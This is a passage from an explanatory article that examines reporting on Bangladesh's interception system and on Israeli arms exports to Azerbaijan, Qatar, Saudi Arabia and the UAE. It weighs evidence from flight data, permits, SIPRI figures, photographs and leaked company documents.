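Even with this new material, The Daily Star did not know how many citizens the interception system had targeted. NTMC acknowledged in 2025 that parts of the system were still running, and said it was drafting an interception law with attention to privacy. The Rapid Action Battalion was also still acquiring the technology. Government records summarised by Dhaka Stream show that it obtained vehicle-mounted interception devices and that, as recently as February 2025, its officers had permission to train in mobile and Wi-Fi interception.

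In December 2025 BSS, Bangladesh's state news agency, reported that an ordinance had abolished NTMC and replaced it with a Centre for Information Support, also under the Home Ministry. The ordinance made it an offence to use SIM registration data for surveillance or harassment. But the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that promotes privacy and free expression in the technology industry, warns in its *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* that the reforms could legitimise extensive state surveillance without adequate safeguards.

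The BNP, whose members had complained of being targeted, took office in February 2026. More than five months later, a joint statement in Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026) found little public sign of a broader review of surveillance and interception. It is unclear which agency now holds the SpearHead system, or whether anyone still uses it.

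## Weapons exports and military AI

For Bangladesh, Yaron had export records that named the equipment, the seller and the buyer. Israel's arms sales to Azerbaijan are harder to document. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, found that Israel omits all its exports of major arms to Azerbaijan from its reports to the United Nations. In March 2023, Avi Scharf and Yaron used public aviation data to investigate the trade. They counted 92 landings since 2016 by cargo planes of the Azerbaijani carrier Silk Way Airlines at Ovda, an Israeli air force base north of Eilat.

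### The flights to Ovda

Most aircraft broadcast their identity and position by radio, and public websites collect the signals, so anyone can see where a plane has landed, but not what it was carrying. Scharf and Yaron inferred the cargo from the choice of airport. Aviation industry sources told them that Israeli law forbids routine explosives flights from Ben-Gurion, the main international airport, because it lies in a densely populated area. The sources also said that explosives could enter or leave the country by air only through the Ovda airfield.

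Silk Way had no obvious commercial reason to use Ovda. It already flew Boeing 747 freighters between Baku and Ben-Gurion three times a week, and in 2022 it was the third-largest foreign cargo carrier there. It sent old Ilyushin-76 transport planes to Ovda, where they usually spent about two hours on the ground before flying home. Some used the official call sign of Azerbaijan's Defence Ministry.

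The article's best evidence is an exemption that Giora Romm, then head of Israel's Civil Aviation Authority, signed in October 2013, allowing Silk Way to fly explosives from Ovda to a military airfield on the outskirts of Baku. The authority published it on its website, with safety conditions and a list of the approved aircraft. In 2016 Silk Way received a second exemption so that planes too loud for Israeli noise standards could keep flying to Ovda. These documents established the route's purpose before the first of the 92 flights, which the flight data could not have done.

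Scharf and Yaron also found that flights became more frequent in mid-2016, in late 2020 and at the end of 2021. Each rise coincided with fighting between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region of Azerbaijan that then had a mostly Armenian population. The pattern makes a military cargo more likely, but it is less useful for determining whether the planes were bringing weapons for a coming offensive or replacing what the army had already fired. The four-day war of 2016, for example, took place in April, so deliveries that summer look more like resupply.

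The permit allowed Silk Way to carry explosives but does not prove that every plane did. Some flights may have carried spare parts or equipment without explosives, or brought weapons back for repair. The weapons that passed through Israel were also not necessarily all Israeli. According to SIPRI, Azerbaijan received Slovak artillery and Czech rocket launchers in 2017 and 2018 through a company in Israel. The Haaretz article mentions a 2018 Czech media investigation that described such a deal, with Silk Way at its centre, as a way around an arms embargo. Most of the 92 flights very probably carried weapons or ammunition, but the quantity of Israeli arms can't be worked out from the number of flights.

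### Israel's share of Azerbaijan's weapons

Citing SIPRI, Scharf and Yaron wrote that Israel had been responsible for almost 70% of Azerbaijan's weapons since 2016. SIPRI estimated that Israel accounted for 69% of Azerbaijan's imports of major arms between 2016 and 2020. That figure covers only imports in those five years, not all the weapons the army owned, and the period ended more than two years before the article appeared. From 2011 to 2020, Israel's share of imports was 27% and Russia's was 60%.

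Israel supplied 27% of Azerbaijan's major arms imports over the decade and 69% in its second half. Even if every Israeli delivery arrived in the second half, that half could account for no more than about 39% of the decade's imports. Azerbaijan must therefore have imported at least three-fifths of the decade's major arms before 2016, mostly from Russia. It went to war in 2020 with a largely Russian arsenal, supplemented by newer Israeli weapons.

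Israeli weapons still mattered a great deal in the 2020 war. SIPRI lists Israeli reconnaissance drones, guided missiles, ballistic missiles and loitering munitions among the weapons known to have been used. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it and explodes. Azerbaijan received its first Harop, a loitering munition made by the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), around 2015 and used Harops widely in the 2020 war. Some analysts consider such drones an important part of Azerbaijan's superiority over Armenia. Human Rights Watch reported that Azerbaijan also used older Israeli-made LAR-160 rockets to fire cluster munitions at residential areas of Nagorno-Karabakh, according to the Haaretz article, which adds that Armenia fired Russian-made ones.

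SIPRI's figures and the flight count both indicate heavy traffic from Israel between 2016 and 2020, but the figures can't confirm the count plane by plane. SIPRI says that little is known about how many weapons Israel delivered, and some of the biggest items, such as patrol ships, did not come by cargo plane. Azerbaijani factories also produced some of the drones locally with the Israeli company Aeronautics. In 2021 Israeli prosecutors indicted Aeronautics for breaking the defence export law in its dealings with a major client, but a court order keeps the details secret.

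### The offensive of September 2023

Six months after the article appeared, Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh in a 24-hour assault. More than 100,000 people, over 80% of the region's ethnic Armenians, fled within two weeks. The news agency AP (2023) repeated the Haaretz method and found that at least six Silk Way flights had landed at Ovda between 1 September and 17 September, two days before the assault began. Some of the planes flew on to Ganja, Azerbaijan's second-largest city, just north of Nagorno-Karabakh.

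The 92 flights Haaretz reported average about 13 a year, or fewer than one every 17 days at Ovda. Six in 17 days is a striking increase, and this time the flights came before the fighting. However, AP did not report how often the planes had come earlier in 2023, so the six may have been part of a longer run of deliveries. Armenia's ambassador to Israel, Arman Akopian, told AP that flights had arrived every other day during the 2020 war and that the new ones had the same intensity. Akopian represented a party to the conflict, but others can check such a claim against public flight data.

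AP wrongly dates the Haaretz count to 2016–2020. Scharf and Yaron reported a rise in traffic at the end of 2021 and seven more flights after the Israeli defence minister visited Baku in October 2022.

Israel's Defence Ministry declined to comment to AP on the flights, and IAI would not discuss Azerbaijan's use of its weapons. Azerbaijan's ambassador to Israel, Mukhtar Mammadov, also declined to discuss the flights, but said of Israel's military support in general, "We're not hiding it." Arkady Milman, a former Israeli ambassador to Azerbaijan, defended the relationship as a partnership to contain Iran. Azerbaijan borders Iran and supplies at least 40% of Israel's oil. Avidan Freedman, whose organisation Yanshoof campaigns against Israeli arms sales to human rights violators, argued that Jews should recognise the Armenians' fear of ethnic cleansing and refuse to be accomplices. The strategic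 case for the alliance doesn't explain why Israel would keep delivering weapons while Western governments were urging peace talks, if that is what the September planes carried.

### Missile protection for Qatar's royal aircraft

Unlike Azerbaijan, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have no diplomatic relations with Israel, but Haaretz reported on 28 June 2026 that both had received military equipment from IAI and from Elbit Systems, Israel's largest arms manufacturer. The newspaper's post on X, which Libnanews (2026) reproduced, credits the account @oyoyoy. The account is probably Yaron's, since its name repeats his initials and he covers arms exports, but no readily available source identifies its owner.

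According to L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly sold advanced military systems to Qatar and Saudi Arabia* (2026), Haaretz found Elbit's C-MUSIC system on three of the Qatari royal family's 11 aircraft (two Boeing 747s and an Airbus A340-500). The system detects the launch of a heat-seeking missile and points an infrared beam at it, which stops the missile from following the plane. It works particularly well against shoulder-fired missiles. The three aircraft received the system between 2020 and 2022, during maintenance in Basel, Switzerland.

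Haaretz identified the equipment partly from photographs of the aircraft on foreign visits. Al Manassa's *Haaretz: Israeli firms supplied Qatar, Saudi Arabia with defense systems* (2026) describes pictures from the emir's visit to El Salvador in September 2023 that show the system under the fuselage. A photograph from Algeria in March 2024 also shows it. Because the pictures come from separate trips, a misleading angle or a temporary fitting is unlikely. Photographs can't show who sold the system to Qatar or whether Israel licensed the sale.

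Other journalists had already reported parts of this trade. In August 2025 Israel Hayom's *Qatar emerges as regional air power with US and Israeli technology* cited MEMRI, a research group that monitors Middle Eastern media, as saying that Elbit and another Israeli company, Rafael, had sold advanced technology to Qatar's air force, and that senior IAI executives had visited Doha at least 20 times. Ynet's *Netanyahu authorized covert defense exports to Qatar* cited a report by the journalist Ben Caspit that the Defence Ministry had approved deals between Qatar and all three companies, with final authorisation from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. If Caspit is right, the companies did not evade Israel's export controls, and the government is responsible for the sales. Haaretz mainly added details of particular aircraft, equipment and contracts.

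The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reported that intermediaries had earned hundreds of thousands of dollars in commissions on the aircraft protection systems, according to IsraelInfo, a Russian-language news site in Israel. The subject was sensitive because investigators were already examining links between Netanyahu's associates and Qatar in the Qatargate affair.

### Parts for F-15 jets

The rest of the equipment reached the Gulf through the American company Boeing. In 2017 Boeing won a contract to build F-15QA fighters for Qatar, which had received 36 of them by 2023. Its Israeli subcontractors included two Elbit subsidiaries, IAI's aviation division and the smaller firms TAT Technologies and Beth-El Industries. The main Israeli-linked product was the JHMCS helmet, which projects flight data onto the visor and lets the pilot aim missiles. Collins Elbit Vision Systems, a joint venture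 between Elbit and the American company RTX, makes the helmets. Qatar bought 160 of them.

Saudi Arabia was an indirect customer in the same way. US documents list 462 JHMCS helmets and 462 pairs of night-vision goggles for its F-15SA jets, and Haaretz found pictures of Saudi pilots wearing the helmets. The pictures are good evidence that Saudi Arabia received helmets, but not that it received all 462. IsraelInfo links the number to a Pentagon document marked 10-43, apparently the notice that Congress received in 2010, before the sale. Such notices usually state the most a customer may buy.

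An American manufacturer chose Israeli and part-Israeli suppliers for fighters that Washington had agreed to sell, so it is too simple to say that Israel sold fighter components to Saudi Arabia. But the Israeli firms knew which air force would fly the jets, at least where they signed contracts for a Qatari or Saudi programme. Supplying the helmets is also more questionable than supplying the C-MUSIC missile protection, which is defensive and used by several NATO countries on official aircraft. A JHMCS helmet makes a fighter pilot more dangerous, and Netanyahu later ordered a strike on Hamas leaders in Qatar's capital.

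L'Orient Today noted that the parties had never confirmed any Israeli arms sale to the two countries. Press accounts of the investigation include no reply from Elbit, IAI, Boeing or any of the governments.

### What the Gulf deals were worth

Haaretz's post puts the sales at "hundreds of millions of shekels". NEWSru.co.il, another Russian-language Israeli site, also uses shekels, while IsraelInfo and Al Manassa give the figure as hundreds of millions of dollars. Harici's *Qatar and Saudi Arabia acquire hundreds of millions of dollars in Israeli defense technology* uses dollars in its headline and shekels in the text. A dollar was worth roughly 3.5 shekels in the late 2010s, so the total could be more than three times as large if the figure is in dollars.

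The individual contracts resolve most of the discrepancy. Israeli subcontracts for the Qatari jets were worth between $150 million and $250 million, which appears to include $35 million for the helmets. The Saudi helmets were worth about $100 million, close to the total for 462 helmets at the reported price of $200,000 each. Together, the contracts were worth $250 million to $350 million, or about 875 million to 1.2 billion shekels at the earlier exchange rate. Both descriptions fit the lower end of that range, so the dollar figure is not a gross exaggeration. The Israeli companies' income was smaller because RTX is a partner in the joint venture that makes the helmets.

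This sum excludes the royal aircraft's protection system. The system's price is unknown, but Harici estimates it at more than $200 million, based on contracts with European countries and NATO. Harici also says that all 11 royal aircraft carry the system, while the other accounts say three. For three planes, $200 million would be nearly $67 million each, so the estimate probably assumes a larger order.

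### Elbit's offers to the United Arab Emirates

On 3 August 2026 Haaretz reported on Elbit's business with the United Arab Emirates, which established relations with Israel in 2020 under the Abraham Accords. This time the evidence was leaked company documents. A post that the newspaper shared credits @oyoyoy and @omerbenj, evidently Omer Benjakob, according to Libnanews.

Al Manassa's *Leaked files reveal Elbit arms deals with UAE, report says* (2026) gives a detailed summary. In January 2022 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked Abu Dhabi with missiles and drones, killing three people. The UAE then told Elbit that it urgently needed six Hermes 900 drones. In March 2022 Elbit offered two systems with three aircraft each, plus cameras, ground stations and equipment for intercepting mobile phone communications. Each system cost about $90 million. The UAE was interested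 in as many as 15 systems, for about $1.3 billion.

Semafor's *Israel's largest defense firm discussed sales to UAE* (2026) describes this as 45 aircraft on top of the first six. Al Manassa's account of 45 in total fits the figures better, since 15 systems of three drones make 45, and 15 times $90 million is $1.35 billion.

Company documents can reveal prices, specifications and conditions that flight data and photographs cannot. They also offer a rare look at an individual export decision. The documents show that in 2021 the Defence Ministry allowed Elbit to sell the UAE, a new partner, Hermes 900 drones that could gather intelligence but not strike, and SkyStriker loitering munitions with a range of no more than 60 kilometres.

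The UAE also asked for four intelligence-gathering aircraft, but the documents do not establish whether that sale went ahead. Haaretz suggested that the UAE might already own SkyStrikers because a 2023 offer described another drone, the Hermes 650, as compatible with them. This is weak evidence, since a manufacturer would also advertise compatibility to a customer who had bought neither product. In November 2025, Elbit announced a $2.3 billion contract with an unnamed international customer, which a French magazine identified as the UAE.

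Readily available public sources list no article by Yaron on AI in weapons or targeting. Haaretz's June 2026 report on AI in Israeli drone operations carries only Benjakob's byline. *AI-powered Israeli drones serve as 'Server in the Sky' for surveillance* summarises that report.
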